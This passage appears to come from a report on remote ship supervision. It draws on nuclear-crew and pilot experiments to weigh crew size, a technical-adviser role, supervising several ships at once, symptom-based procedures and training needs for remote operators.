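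Crew size is the biggest obstacle to applying the nuclear results. Four or five people dealt with one reactor, while the SAFEMASS concept had two operators for three ships, so each reactor had at least six times as many people as each ship. Members of the reactor crews also corrected one another. In three of the crews that began with an implausible explanation of the leak, someone other than its proposer suggested a better one. An operator working alone would have to notice their own mistake. A study published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with eight crews from the Loviisa plant in Finland, found that both crew size and plant type affected performance.

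A remote centre could copy the role of the nuclear technical adviser, who watches the critical functions while colleagues work through the procedure. On a ship, these functions might be steering, propulsion, electrical power, position and distance from danger. One adviser could serve several operators as long as their ships did not get into trouble at the same time. An adviser seems more useful than a second person reading the same checklist, because the adviser would look for signs that the checklist was not working.

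The number of ships each operator supervises is a separate problem from crew size. The nuclear crews and pilots in these experiments dealt with a single plant or aircraft, so they never had to remember which of several machines a reading came from or which had already lost a backup. None of the results shows that someone who can diagnose a difficult fault on one ship could do so while watching two others, and the Trondheim results with three ferries suggest that many could not.

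Nuclear procedures also benefit from fairly stable designs. Owners of similar reactors developed common guidelines, which individual plants adapted, so when one plant found a gap, others could correct it too. Ships in a remotely supervised fleet may differ a lot, and crews or repair yards may change them without telling the centre. Symptom-based procedures would suit such a fleet better than long lists of causes, because a symptom such as "the rudder does not follow commands" means much the same on every ship. The centre would still need to know which pumps, power supplies and anchors each ship has.

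The people in these experiments had far more practice than most remote operators will have for years. The nuclear crews were in regular simulator refresher training. The pilots at Delft averaged about 8,400 flight hours, roughly 70 times the watchkeeping hours that the British scheme requires for a remote operator's first certificate, though candidates also bring their earlier maritime training. Even so, eight of the ten pilots who had practised predictable failures did not land on the runway when two failures occurred together. A remote centre that has time for only a few drills should therefore make the faults unpredictable.
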